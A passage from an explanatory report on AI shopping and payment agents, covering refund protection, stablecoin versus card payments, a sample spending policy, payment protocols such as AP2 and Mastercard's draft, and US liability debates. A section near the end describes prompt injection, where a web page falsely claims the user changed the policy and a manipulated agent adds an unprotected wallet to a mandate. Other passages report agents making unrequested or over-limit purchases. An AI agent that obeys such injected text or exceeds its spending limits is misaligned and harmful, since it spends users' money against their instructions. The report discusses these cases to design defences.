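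An agent can price protection directly by adding the expected unrecovered loss to each offer, as in the earlier formula. If the traveller recovers 80% of a loss when paying by card and 10% when paying in stablecoins, a $10 stablecoin discount on a $400 room is worth taking only if fewer than about 3.6% of bookings fail. The agent has to estimate that rate. If it guesses 1% when the true rate is 10%, it gives up protection worth $28 for a $10 discount, and the traveller loses $18 on average. If it guesses 10% when the true rate is 1%, it turns down the discount to keep protection worth $2.80, and the traveller is $7.20 worse off on average. Much of the evidence for the estimate comes from reviews and ratings, which a dishonest seller can fake.

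With a flat surcharge, the agent doesn't have to estimate the chance that a purchase will fail. The user could tell it to treat any payment without refund rights as 3% more expensive, so that $390 counts as $401.70 and the card becomes the cheaper option. But this in effect assumes that roughly 4% of purchases fail whoever the seller is, which is too high for a reliable hotel chain and much too low for a fraudster.

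Requiring an agent to ask the user before it pays leaves the decision to the person who knows whether they can afford the loss. But if the agent must ask about every purchase above a set price, many of the prompts will be needless. Suppose the threshold is $20 and an agent makes five purchases above it each week, only one of which has a cheaper, unprotected price. The agent would ask 260 questions a year, 208 of them about purchases with no such option. The wording of the prompt also matters, since "Save $10 by paying in USDC?" and "Give up your right to a refund for $10?" describe the same offer, and a developer who earns a commission on stablecoin payments would prefer the first.

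### A sample policy

The policy below combines the four methods. The amounts are examples that a user could change.

```
GOAL
Buy what I ask for at the lowest total price, within these rules.

A user's instructions to a payment agent can define three terms. A payment is "protected" if someone other than the seller can get the user's money back when the purchase never arrives. A credit or debit card that the seller charges qualifies, as does escrow that an independent party controls until after delivery. A seller's own refund promise, an instant bank transfer, and a card payment that only buys tokens or fills a wallet do not qualify. The "total" is everything the user has paid the seller in the past 30 days, plus the current purchase. A "known seller" is one the user has named, or one with at least a year of sales records on a site that the seller doesn't control.

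One design gives the agent a short list of rules. The first always applies: the agent doesn't pay anyone whom no service has screened against sanctions lists, and it doesn't sell the user's other assets to fund a payment unless the user agrees. The agent then follows the first of the remaining rules that fits. If the total is $5 or less, it pays the cheapest way. If the seller is not known, it uses the cheapest protected method, or, if there is none, doesn't buy and tells the user why. If the seller is known and an unprotected method saves 3% or more or is the only method, the agent asks the user, giving the prices and what the user would lose. For purchases under $1, the user's answer holds for 30 days. In all other cases, the agent uses the cheapest protected method, choosing a credit card over a debit card if they cost the same.

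IF I DON'T ANSWER WITHIN 6 HOURS
Use the cheapest protected method. If there is none, don't buy.

AFTER PAYING
Tell me how you paid, any cheaper offer you refused, and how I can
get a refund.

LIMITS OUTSIDE THE AGENT
My stablecoin wallet never holds more than $25 unless I add money
for a purchase I have approved. My card token stops at $450.
```

In the hotel example, suppose the booking site is a known seller. Paying by stablecoin would save 2.5%, which is less than 3%, so Rule 5 applies and the agent pays $400 by credit card without asking. It then tells the traveller about the $390 offer. By the earlier formula, this policy costs the traveller an average of $1.60 if 3% of bookings fail and saves them an average of $4 if 5% fail.

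The $0.05 data purchase falls under Rule 2, and the agent pays in stablecoins through a facilitator that screens the seller. The hundredth such purchase within 30 days brings the total to $5, and Rule 2 no longer applies to the next one. If the seller is known and doesn't take cards, the agent asks whether to continue, then doesn't ask again for a month.

Suppose a seller with no sales record offers a $60 item for $54 in stablecoins. Under Rule 3, the agent pays $60 by card without asking the user. If the seller accepted only stablecoins, the agent wouldn't buy. The discount would be worth taking if fewer than about 14% of such purchases failed. The extra $6 buys protection worth $2.10 if 5% fail and $12.60 if 30% fail. The agent can't reliably estimate the failure rate, though the large discount is a warning.

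The policy still has gaps. A fraudster with a hundred shop names could take $5 under each name without breaking Rule 2. The agent might also accept a fake sales record, or an escrow company that the seller secretly owns. The $25 wallet limit keeps the loss from the fraudster's shops small even if the agent misjudges every one. Payment companies and protocol designers have built several ways to set such limits.

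### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* records the user's permission in two signed mandates, a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for how it may pay.

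If the user won't be there to approve the final purchase, the agent first drafts an "open" version of each mandate, which contains limits instead of final details. A trusted screen, which can't be run by a language model, shows the drafts to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. When the agent finds something suitable, the merchant signs the checkout, and the agent signs "closed" mandates for that one purchase. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the closed payment mandate with the user's limits and releases a payment token if it falls within them. The merchant checks the closed checkout mandate in the same way before completing the sale.

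| Mandate | Limits the user can set in advance | What the closed version records |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchants; items and quantities | The checkout that the merchant signed and a hash that identifies it |
| Payment | Payees; payment instruments; bank-payment providers; amount range; total budget; how often the agent may pay; payment date; the checkout mandate it belongs to | Payee, amount, payment instrument and transaction ID, with optional details such as the payment date and risk data |

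Under AP2, a payment mandate can list the instruments that the agent may use, so a traveller can include a credit card and leave out a stablecoin wallet. The list names particular instruments, so the traveller can't allow a whole class, such as every method with chargebacks. No single limit links the method to the price, but the traveller could use two mandates, one allowing the wallet for payments up to $5 and the other allowing the card for payments from $5.01 to $450.

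The mandates in AP2's current version, 0.2, have no field for requiring that a purchase be refundable. An older version had one called "required_refundability", and its sample message for the request "some cool red shoes in my size" set that field to true.

Anyone can define a new limit by giving it a name, a data format and a procedure for checking it. The procedure would be the hard part. In one of AP2's examples, the merchant's signed checkout contains the words "30-day returns". A program can easily find those words, but it can't check whether the seller will honour the promise or whether anyone can enforce it.

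Adoption is also a problem. A verifier must reject any limit it doesn't recognize, though it may then ask the user to approve the purchase directly. Until merchants and wallets support a refundability limit, a traveller who signs one will get many refusals and requests for approval. Rejecting the limit is safer than ignoring it, but would bring back the excess of prompts.

Small errors in a machine-readable limit can also matter. AP2 requires the maximum amount in whole cents, yet one of its examples sets a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. A program that read this as cents would block any purchase above about a dollar, while one that mistook cents for dollars would treat a limit of 20,000 cents ($200) as $20,000.

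### The OpenAI and Stripe protocol

The Agentic Commerce Protocol is the specification used for purchases inside ChatGPT. xpay's *ACP* lists OpenAI, the payment company Stripe, and Meta as the protocol's founding maintainers and dates the stable revision April 17, 2026. The protocol's central safeguard is a payment token that works only within narrow limits.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* gives an example in which OpenAI sends the payment processor a card number and an "allowance" for one payment of up to $100 to one merchant, in one checkout session, before an expiry date. The processor returns a token that stands in for the card. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes Stripe's version, the shared payment token, which never reveals the card number to the seller. A sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* specifies the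 payment method and the seller, has a limit of $10, and expires 24 hours after it is created.

These tokens restrict the payment method strictly, because each one refers to a method someone has already chosen. An agent with a token for the traveller's credit card can't use it to send stablecoins. But the allowance has no field for refund terms. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant and its payment processor still handle refunds and chargebacks.

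The user's protection depends on the payment method behind the token. The lenders Affirm and Klarna also use Stripe's tokens (Digital Commerce 360, 2026), so a token can lead to a buy now, pay later loan, which has different dispute rights from a credit card. A $400 limit on the token does not indicate which rights apply.

### Card network tokens

Visa and Mastercard issue tokens for agents too, and these network tokens can work at many shops, unlike an allowance for a single checkout. In American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, Viraj Gupta of Stripe says that the networks limit the tokens to "the customer's intent" and that an agent can use them wherever a seller accepts agentic payments on the network. The payment stays on the card network, so the traveller keeps the card's usual dispute process.

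Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, describes how a network could check that intent using three layers of signed records. The card's provider signs a credential that links the user to the card and lasts about a year. The user signs limits for the agent, which last between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent then signs the final purchase in a record that expires after about five minutes.

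Software checks the amount, payee and merchant at the time of payment, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are included only for information. If a traveller asks for a refundable room and the agent puts "refundable" in the description, a network that follows the draft would still approve a non-refundable room at the right price from the right merchant.

| System | Amount | Seller | Payment method | Refund terms |
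|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, version 0.2 | Range and total budget | List | List of instruments | No limit available |
| OpenAI and Stripe protocol | Maximum | One merchant | Fixed by the token | No field in the allowance |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, draft 0.1 | Range | List | Card named in the credential | Not among the limits that software checks |

EMVCo, which maintains the card industry's technical standards for chip cards and online card payments, has also released a draft framework for agentic payments. It would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer had authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). That would help an issuer deal with an agent that overspent.

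### Proof of permission and proof of benefit

All these records are meant to show that a user authorized a payment. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says dispute processes and regulators need to know what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. If a traveller signs a limit of $400 and the agent pays $390 to a permitted payee, all three answers can be satisfactory and every signature valid, even though the traveller arrives to find no hotel.

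In *ADRP*, which proposes a protocol for disputes between agents, Stone (2026) objects that earlier designs treat a valid cryptographic proof as if it showed that the parties fulfilled their contract. In the hotel example, the proof shows who approved the payment but not whether anyone provided a room.

Mandates can help either side in a dispute. If the agent pays $600 against a signed limit of $400, the record shows that somebody should have stopped the payment, which supports the traveller's claim. If the traveller says that nobody approved a $390 booking, the merchant can produce the mandate and probably win. Mastercard lists chargebacks from unauthorized agent transactions among the merchant risks that its system addresses. In a complaint about non-delivery, the traveller can cite the checkout that the merchant signed, which records what the merchant promised. A credit card issuer has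 to consider such a complaint, but after a final stablecoin payment no bank has to, even if the traveller has the same evidence. Both AP2 and Mastercard's draft leave dispute resolution to others.

Proving that the payment served the user is harder still, because that depends on whether the seller delivered and whether the method suited the user's circumstances. A reviewer would also need to know the alternatives. AP2's closed payment mandate records the instrument the agent used but has no field for those it rejected, so a reviewer who sees a $390 stablecoin payment can't tell from the mandate that the traveller could have paid $400 by card. The sample policy therefore requires the agent to report cheaper offers it refused. An auditor looking for hidden commissions would also need to see the more expensive offers it refused.

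### Escrow and refundable stablecoin payments

In the refundable x402 scheme described earlier, the buyer's protection depends on who controls the escrowed money. The buyer gains nothing if the seller controls the release, but if the buyer controls it, a dishonest guest can stay at the hotel and then withhold the money. A timer could pay the seller the day after check-in unless the buyer objects, but someone would still have to settle the objections. If an independent reviewer charges $30 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each dispute, each dispute costs $7.50. If 3% of bookings lead to a dispute, that adds about 23 cents per booking, which is affordable for a hotel, but for a $5 purchase, one dispute costs more than the item.

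The delay in escrow is more expensive for travel. If the traveller books in January for July, the hotel waits six months for its $390. At 5% annual interest, the wait costs $9.75, almost the whole $10 discount. For a parcel that arrives in three days, it would cost about 16 cents. Escrow therefore suits goods that arrive quickly much better than rooms booked far ahead. Card networks avoid most of this delay by paying the merchant first and recovering the money later if a dispute succeeds.

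### Compliance checks before settlement

*Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* also uses escrow, but to stop agents from making payments that break financial rules. Staff at Singapore's central bank and media regulator wrote the paper in a personal capacity. In its design, the buyer's agent signs an x402-style authorization, and a separate compliance agent passes it to a program on the blockchain. The program checks the sanctions lists and the source of the buyer's funds before any money moves. It returns a pass, a fail or "pending", and the blockchain records the result.

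In the paper's first demonstration, the payment passes every check and settles immediately. In the second, the payment is over the limit for payments without proof of where the money came from, so the compliance agent suggests splitting it. The seller gets the permitted part at once, and the rest goes into escrow until the buyer supplies the proof.

Suppose the permitted amount were $200 and the hotel had closed. The hotel's owner would still receive $200 immediately, and the other $190 once the traveller proved it came from wages. The escrow condition concerns only the buyer's money, not the room. In the earlier formula, this design lowers the legal cost *e* and leaves the recovery share *s* unchanged. A developer could probably add a check that holds the money until the guest arrives, but the paper includes no test of one. Its evaluation consists of the two demonstrations, with no measurements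 of speed, cost or errors.

### Accounts with limits built in

*AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a bank that runs as a set of programs on a blockchain. Owners deposit stablecoins and give each agent a mandate with a maximum payment, a total allowance for each period, an expiry date and a list of permitted payees. The programs check every payment against the mandate. If both parties have accounts at the bank, it just changes their balances. Otherwise it sends stablecoins to the payee.

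The design puts a firm limit on what a thief can take with an agent's stolen key. If *A* is the allowance per period, *W* is the length of a period and *T* is how long the thief has the key before the owner cancels the mandate, then:

**maximum loss = the smaller of the money in the account and *A* × (*T* ÷ *W*, rounded up, + 1)**

If the allowance is $50 a day and a theft lasts 36 hours, the thief can take at most $150, because 36 hours can overlap three daily periods. In the formula, *T* ÷ *W* is 36 ÷ 24 = 1.5, which rounds up to 2, and adding 1 for the extra overlap gives 3 × $50 = $150. The thief can send this money only to payees on the list.

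This limits theft and runaway spending, but it doesn't recover money paid to a permitted hotel that fails to provide what was booked. A payment to a hotel without an AgentBank account is an ordinary stablecoin transfer. Even between two AgentBank accounts, the operator can't change balances, so it can't reverse a disputed payment as the banks in a card network can.

The design also adds a risk that an ordinary wallet doesn't have, because the bank invests part of the deposits. If losses left the bank with 95% of what it owed, it would send an outside hotel $370.50 for a $390 payment and still deduct $390 from the traveller's account. The traveller might then have to make up the difference to get the room.

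Xiang and colleagues tested how cheaply the system runs and how well it copes with a shortage of cash:

- **Computing cost.** An internal payment used 61,353 units of gas, the measure of work on the blockchain, compared with 65,222 for the type of transfer that x402 uses. A payment to an outsider used 108,095.
- **Idle money.** In a simulation of 1,000 agents, pooling deposits reduced the money sitting unused by 52–77% compared with a separate wallet for each agent.
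- **Payments in a crisis.** They replayed the April 2026 freeze of a large crypto lending market, with customers withdrawing 10% of deposits. By value, 6.5% of payments failed for agents that held the market's own tokens. A bank with 10% of deposits in reserve had 0.4% fail, and one with 15% had none.
- **Bank runs.** Once a loss became public, simulated automated depositors emptied the reserve within 27 seconds, long before most human owners would react.

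No test involved a seller that took the money and failed to deliver. The percentages of "failed" payments in these results count payments that didn't go through, and a traveller booking a fake hotel would keep their money if that happened.

### Why limits work better outside the model

Other text that a model reads can weaken the effect of a policy in its prompt. In an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 made 17% of the forbidden purchases even when it had the shopper's rules in writing. A malicious web page could lead to more forbidden purchases by including text that says the user has changed the policy.

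AP2's design assumes that nobody can reliably prevent such prompt injection. It treats every language model as a possible attacker and requires ordinary, predictable code to check the mandates. If a page persuades the agent to send $390 from a wallet that holds $25, the payment fails. A mandate that lists only a credit card also blocks the payment, provided the wallet won't pay without a matching mandate. An agent that holds the keys to a self-custodied wallet can ignore AP2 and pay any seller that doesn't ask for a mandate, unless the wallet has limits of its own.

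Protection also depends on who checks the limits. Under AP2, the merchant checks those on the checkout, while the credential provider checks those on the payment. A merchant that wants to avoid chargebacks has little reason to enforce a refundability rule strictly. The rule would be safer in the payment mandate, where a company on the buyer's side could check it.

Enforcement outside the agent can still fail because the agent drafts the mandates that the user signs. A manipulated agent could add the stablecoin wallet to the list of permitted instruments, and the user might sign the mandate without reading it. Limits that the user sets once, in the wallet or banking app, avoid this problem because the agent does not draft them.

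Code can enforce the sample policy's $5 and $25 limits exactly, but it can't judge whether an escrow company is independent or a sales record is genuine. A sensible division would let the model make those judgments and use code to limit how much money the model's mistakes can lose.

### Who funds the refund

A limit on an agent can block a payment but can't refund one. Card refunds come from the merchant or its acquirer, British scam refunds come from the payer's and recipient's banks, and escrow refunds come from money that the seller hasn't yet received. Nobody has agreed to refund a stablecoin payment once it is final, and neither a careful prompt nor a perfectly enforced mandate changes that. Prompts and mandates can only steer the agent towards a payment method whose refunds somebody has already agreed to fund, or stop it from buying.

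Funding a refund costs about the same whoever does it. A wallet company could insure stablecoin bookings so that customers recover as much as they would with a card. But if 3% of bookings failed, payouts would average $8.40 per booking, which together with the company's own expenses would use up most or all of the $10 discount. A card company could promise to cover agents' mistakes and pay for it out of card fees.

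A seller could also put up a deposit for refunds. A deposit works for occasional failures, but much less well if the seller closes. Suppose a booking site has deposited $4,000 and has taken $390 each from 500 travellers who haven't yet stayed. If the site goes bankrupt, it owes them $195,000, but the deposit covers only $8 each. An insurer or wallet company could promise full refunds, but it would have to vet sellers and hold back some of their money, as acquirers do now, and pass on the cost in its fees.

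## Proposals in the United States

US policymakers could require someone to fund refunds for agents' payments, or let companies decide whether to offer them. The debate has mostly been about mistakes, such as an agent spending $600 when the limit was $400. There has been much less discussion of agents that follow their instructions and choose a payment system without refunds.

### Eight options from the bankers' symposium

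The Consumer Bankers Association raised the second problem in January 2026, when it warned that agents seeking lower prices may send payments over new systems, and that consumers could benefit at first and suffer later. Its symposium, which the National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America attended, produced eight possible responses. The table shows how each response applies to both problems and lists the main objections in the association's paper.

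| Option | Agent's mistakes | Choice of payment rail | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | No help | No help | Gaps in the law may widen before anyone closes them |
| State licensing | A bond could repay some losses | No help | Heavy burden on start-ups |
| Disputes like those over credit reports | Investigation and correction | Could reveal the reason for the choice | Slow, costly and may expose trade secrets |
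| Ban on kickbacks | No help | Helps only if someone paid the developer | None given |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforcement | Helps if the company misled users | Helps if the company misled users | Small agency; companies learn the rules from cases |
| Certification | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard | Developers may write it to suit themselves |
| Contract terms | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Unclear what would make companies adopt them |
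| Legislation | Could help | Could help | Hard to write one set of rules for everyone |

Participants who wanted to wait pointed to crypto, where they said consumer regulators had let people try products before imposing significant rules. Only a "distinct minority" wanted legislation. Some said any new law should place duties on the people or companies that build the models, so that the user has someone to hold responsible.

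Under the licensing proposal, states would treat AI companies somewhat like money transmitters, reviewing their business plans, checking executives' backgrounds and requiring a surety bond to cover consumers' losses. Getting money transmitter licences in 49 states can take two years and cost more than $1 million, according to the association. The bond might also be too small. If a faulty update made an agent overspend by $200 on each of 10,000 bookings, a $500,000 bond would repay only a quarter of the $2 million loss.

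The dispute system would borrow from the Fair Credit Reporting Act. When someone challenges an entry in their credit file, the credit bureau and the company that supplied the entry must investigate and correct or remove anything inaccurate. The user of an agent could similarly demand the data behind a purchase. For the $390 hotel booking, this could reveal that the agent had also seen a $400 card price, which a signed payment mandate may not record. But the traveller would have nothing to correct, because the agent's data was accurate and $390 was the lower price. The association also doubts that the process could keep up with agents that make payments continuously.

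A kickback ban would be modeled on the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act, which prohibits paying for referrals to services such as title insurance on most mortgages. As the association describes it, the ban would stop an AI company from taking money from merchants to program its agent to buy only from them. That wording would not cover a payment network that rewards developers for each stablecoin payment, and it might not cover a merchant that pays for every booking without demanding exclusivity. A useful ban would have to cover payments from anyone who gains from the agent's choice of seller or payment system. The real estate law also allows payment for services actually performed. If the ban did too, a stablecoin company might call its commission a fee for technical work.

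The FTC could act against an AI company that hid such a commission or falsely promised to protect buyers. It would have little basis for acting against a company whose agent had no hidden incentive and followed its instructions. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also left the FTC with fewer ways to make companies repay their customers.

Certification could include a test of how an agent chooses a payment system. An examiner could run each agent through a simulated booking like the one proposed earlier, including the equal-price test for a developer's bias. The association compares certification with the security standards that companies must meet to handle card data. It acknowledges that a standards body might neglect consumers and would need a way to punish violations. It also acknowledges that US standards may need to apply abroad.

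### The case for private network rules

The association itself prefers private rules that bind developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks. It considers new laws unlikely in the short term and possibly unnecessary. Its main evidence is that the card networks went beyond what the law required when they promised cardholders zero liability for unauthorized payments.

Private rules can also assign losses between companies. When the United States moved to chip cards, the card networks announced that from October 2015 the bank or merchant that hadn't adopted the chip would generally bear the loss from a counterfeit card. That gave both sides a reason to upgrade. A similar rule for agents could charge a disputed payment to a developer whose agent sent no signed instruction, or to a merchant whose system couldn't read one.

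Another industry group, the Secure Technology Alliance's Agentic Trust and Commerce Forum, models itself on the chip-card project. According to Forkast's *The industry builds its own regulator*, the forum plans to bring companies together to address how an agent conveys consent and who is accountable when a purchase goes wrong.

Private rules bind only those who agree to them. A booking site that takes stablecoins directly, or an agent that pays from its own wallet, may not have agreed to any. The rules would therefore work best for card payments, which already have the most protection. A card network could require member agents to warn users before paying outside the network. This would help the traveller, but it would also protect the network's fees, and a stablecoin company would have good reason to complain to competition authorities.

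### The 2025 proposal on stablecoin accounts

The federal government came closest to extending payment protections to stablecoins in January 2025, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed an interpretive rule, a statement of how the agency reads an existing law. Under the proposal, "funds" in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act would have included stablecoins and other assets that people use like money, and "account" would have included wallets that consumers can use to buy things or pay other people.

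Suppose a thief breaks into the traveller's wallet at a crypto company and steals $390. Under the CFPB's reading, a traveller who reported the theft to the company within two business days would have lost at most $50. The company would have owed the other $340, probably from its own money, since it usually can't recover the tokens. It would also have had to investigate reported errors and prove that a disputed payment was authorized.

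The proposal would have done much less about agents. The traveller would probably still have been liable for an agent's overspending under the furnished-access exception, and Regulation E's gaps for undelivered purchases and self-custodied wallets would have remained.

The CFPB took comments until the end of March 2025 and withdrew the proposal in May, after a change of administration. The withdrawal left the courts to decide whether the act covers stablecoins, so a customer whose wallet company refuses a refund may have to sue to find out.

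### Rules under the GENIUS Act

Regulators are writing rules under the GENIUS Act that govern stablecoins themselves rather than the purchases made with them. Heath Tarbert, president of Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, told Congress in September that regulators had proposed thousands of pages of rules on matters from reserves and disclosures to money laundering and market conduct (Tarbert, 2026, *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System*). In August, the Treasury had proposed another set of rules on who may issue, offer and sell stablecoins, and gave the public 60 days to comment.

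The act takes effect on January 18, 2027, or 120 days after the main federal regulators issue final rules, whichever comes first. Rules issued after September 20, 2026 can't make it take effect earlier than January 18.

The act gives buyers no right to dispute a purchase, so regulators have none to implement. Tarbert asked Congress for faithful implementation of the act, an end to routes for evading it, and a law for the wider digital asset markets, but did not ask for a refund right for buyers.

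According to the testimony, a blockchain can make a transfer technically irreversible, but law, contracts and network rules still determine when it is legally final and who bears a loss. Congress could therefore leave the $390 transfer in place and still require a company to pay the traveller back, much as Britain does with instant bank transfers.

### What Congress has discussed

Members of Congress have asked about agents' payments at hearings on broader subjects. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing on June 24, 2026, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, came closest to addressing how agents choose to pay. He suggested that the choice of payment system might become "sort of a side issue" for two agents that had already agreed on everything else, according to the transcript in his *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). But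 the question that followed was about what happens when an agent makes an unauthorized payment.

Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, replied that regulators and Congress should consider the implications carefully. Paridon also asked who counts as the consumer when an agent pays, and whom the institution is serving. Neither speaker proposed a rule.

The Payments Access and Consumer Efficiency (PACE) Act, which members debated that day, could affect agents' choices by changing prices. According to Payments Dive's *Lawmakers spar over payment rails* (2026), the bill would let more financial technology companies, including some that aren't banks, use the Federal Reserve's payment systems. The payment company Stripe backed it, and Rep. Young Kim (2026) argued that it would help small businesses make payroll and pay workers on time. If companies no longer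 needed a partner bank, bank transfers might also become cheaper for merchants. That would give cards useful competition, but merchants could then offer larger discounts for instant transfers, which are as final as stablecoin payments.

The committee returned to agents on September 2, at a general hearing on the economy. The only bill on the agenda in the House Financial Services Committee's *Strengthening the American Economy* (2026) dealt with lending. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* quotes Tarbert as saying that agents need payment systems that are "fast, programmable, and always on". Asked what might have happened without US stablecoin rules, Tarbert cited the risk that agents would use offshore tokens with weaker backing, or that another currency would become more common in payments between machines.

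Representative Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, asked whether "settlement triggers and smart contracts" for agents' payments needed more work. Tarbert agreed and said the industry was in the "early innings". A settlement trigger is a condition that must be met before money moves. Whoever writes it could protect the buyer by holding the $390 until the traveller checks in, or could release the money as soon as the booking site sends a confirmation number.

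Foster, the other main questioner on agents according to PYMNTS, wanted a legally traceable person behind every agent that handles money. Like the identity checks behind Zelle, this requirement could help the traveller find someone to sue, but it wouldn't return the $390.

### What states have done

State officials have so far relied mainly on their existing powers. Kaitlin Asrow, acting superintendent of New York's Department of Financial Services, wants to maintain long-standing consumer protections as the use of AI grows, according to *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026). California's inquiry into bank terms that make customers responsible for losses their agents cause could lead to changes in those terms, but it can't remove the furnished-access exception, which is federal.

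A California law already helps consumers when an agent makes a mistake. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If an agent ignores a traveller's $400 limit, its supplier can't defeat a claim by saying that the agent made its own decision. The traveller still has to prove the rest of the claim, and the law doesn't help much when the agent followed its instructions.

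Illinois's Interchange Fee Prohibition Act bars banks and networks from charging interchange on the tax and tips in a sale. If $43 of the $400 room price were tax, the merchant would save about a dollar at the average rate. This would slightly reduce both the fee that funds card protections and the merchant's incentive to offer a stablecoin discount. America's Credit Unions' *Today* lists the law among the credit unions' concerns about payments policy.

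No state appears to have proposed a rule about which payment systems an agent may choose.

### Who should bear the loss

Suppose the agent books a $600 room despite a firm limit of $400, and the hotel won't cancel the booking. The traveller pays under the approach of several large banks. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported in November that banks were telling customers they could be responsible for agents' errors. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reported that some banks were also rewriting their terms to ban personal agents such as Meta's Muse.

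The banks have a reasonable argument because they didn't choose the agent and often can't see what the customer asked it to do. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes customers who give an agent their username and password, against the bank's terms and before the bank has had a chance to vet it. America's Credit Unions likewise wants Congress to address fraud without shifting liability to financial institutions. Yet Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*, reported that a coalition of global banks has warned that shopping agents may outpace consumer protections. A term that leaves the customer with the loss does not strengthen those protections.

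A New York enforcement attorney took the opposite view at a banking conference in November 2026, saying that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. The provider can test the agent, fix faults and stop it from paying above a limit, none of which the traveller can do. The provider can also spread the cost across all bookings. If one booking in 500 went $200 over the limit and the provider repaid the excess, the average cost would be 40 cents per booking.

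This rule works less well when the instruction is vague. A user who asked for "somewhere decent" could claim that almost any hotel went beyond the instruction, and a provider facing many such claims might refuse vague requests or raise its prices. Some people also build their own agents from free software. This worried participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium because there may be no company to claim against. Other participants doubted that regulators could induce the best behaviour by shifting liability.

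The Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards, an industry group, and Meta have proposed an approach between these positions. BriefGlance's *Financial AI's New Rules* (2026) dates their paper to May 14, 2026. According to FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* (2026), the paper applies the common law of principals and agents, and uses signed mandates and payment tokens to define what an agent may do. Under ordinary agency principles, the traveller would be responsible for payments within the $400 mandate. The dispute over the $600 booking would move to the companies that let the payment through.

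That is more precise than a bank's blanket disclaimer, but it depends on every company reading and enforcing the mandate. The coalition and Meta also hope to forestall "fragmented or rigid regulatory intervention". Meta has its own agent to promote, so it would benefit from a clear limit on its responsibility whether or not that limit is fair to users.

Consumer advocates generally want banks and payment companies to bear more of the loss, because a company can absorb a $400 loss that a household can't. The National Consumer Law Center has long pressed Congress to extend the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to payments that a fraudster tricks someone into making. The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, a 2024 bill that didn't pass, would have done so and split the cost of refunds between the sender's and recipient's institutions. Even under such a law, a court might have to decide whether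 deceiving an agent counts as deceiving its user.

Consumer groups also stress that people need to know their rights. Consumer Reports told a House subcommittee in January 2026 that its research on payment apps and buy now, pay later services had found barriers to refunds, unclear accountability, and confusion among payment app users about their dispute rights. The research covered people using the apps themselves, but the same people will write instructions for agents.

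None of these positions settles the $390 booking, in which the agent kept to its instructions and the seller may have been honest.

A liability rule could cover this case by making the AI company pay the difference in refunds unless it had warned the user. With the recovery shares used earlier, a user would recover $320 from a failed booking by card and $39 in stablecoins, so the company would owe $281. At a 3% failure rate, most companies would find it cheaper to have the agent ask the user first. The rule would need an exemption for very small purchases. It might also encourage companies to hide the warning in their terms, so the warning would have to appear before the payment and state both prices.

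### American Express's cover for agents' errors

In April 2026, American Express announced that it would cover some mistakes by AI agents, without waiting for a law. According to its *The next generation of commerce*, the cover applies to US credit cards that American Express issues. The agent must be registered with the company, use its software kit, and send the company a purchase instruction that the cardholder has authenticated. An eligible error is a purchase that departs from that instruction.

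The cardholder must first try to return the purchase where possible. American Express would then cover the full amount and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. It may refuse claims that depend on subjective words such as "best" or "really nice". Unless otherwise noted, the table applies these terms to a traveller who has authenticated a request for a refundable room in Chicago for up to $400.

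| What happens | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agent books a $600 room | Covered, once the traveller has tried to cancel |
| The agent books a room in the wrong city | Covered, once the traveller has tried to cancel |
| The agent books a non-refundable room | Covered, if the refund condition is in the instruction |
| The traveller asked for a "really nice" room and dislikes it | Probably no cover |
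| The agent buys without any authenticated instruction | No cover under these terms |
| The hotel closes before the stay | The card's ordinary dispute process |
| The agent pays in stablecoins | No cover, because there is no card charge |

The cover could help a lot in cases like the wrong-city booking, where an ordinary chargeback claim would usually fail. But the condition about instructions seriously limits it. When OpenAI's Operator bought eggs that nobody had asked it to buy, there was no approved purchase instruction to compare with the order. American Express plans to verify cardholders' approval before agents pay, which might block such a purchase, and the cardholder might also be able to make an ordinary claim for unauthorized use.

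An agent told to get "the lowest total price" departs from the literal instruction if it pays $400 by card when it could have paid $390 in stablecoins. American Express would probably dispute that claim, but the example shows why a guarantee against departures from instructions can't replace a decision about which protections the user wants.

The cover need not be very expensive. If one $400 purchase in 200 went wrong and merchants took back half of those, the remaining refunds would average $1 per purchase, about a tenth of a typical card fee. Error rates could be much higher, especially at first, and other charges would add to the cost.

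When American Express announced the cover, it promised it only for "the future". It had released three parts of its kit but was still developing the specification for registering agents, and nobody could qualify until that was finished. It had not yet published a list of registered agents or the full terms, and it reserved the right to change the terms at any time.

### Visa and Mastercard

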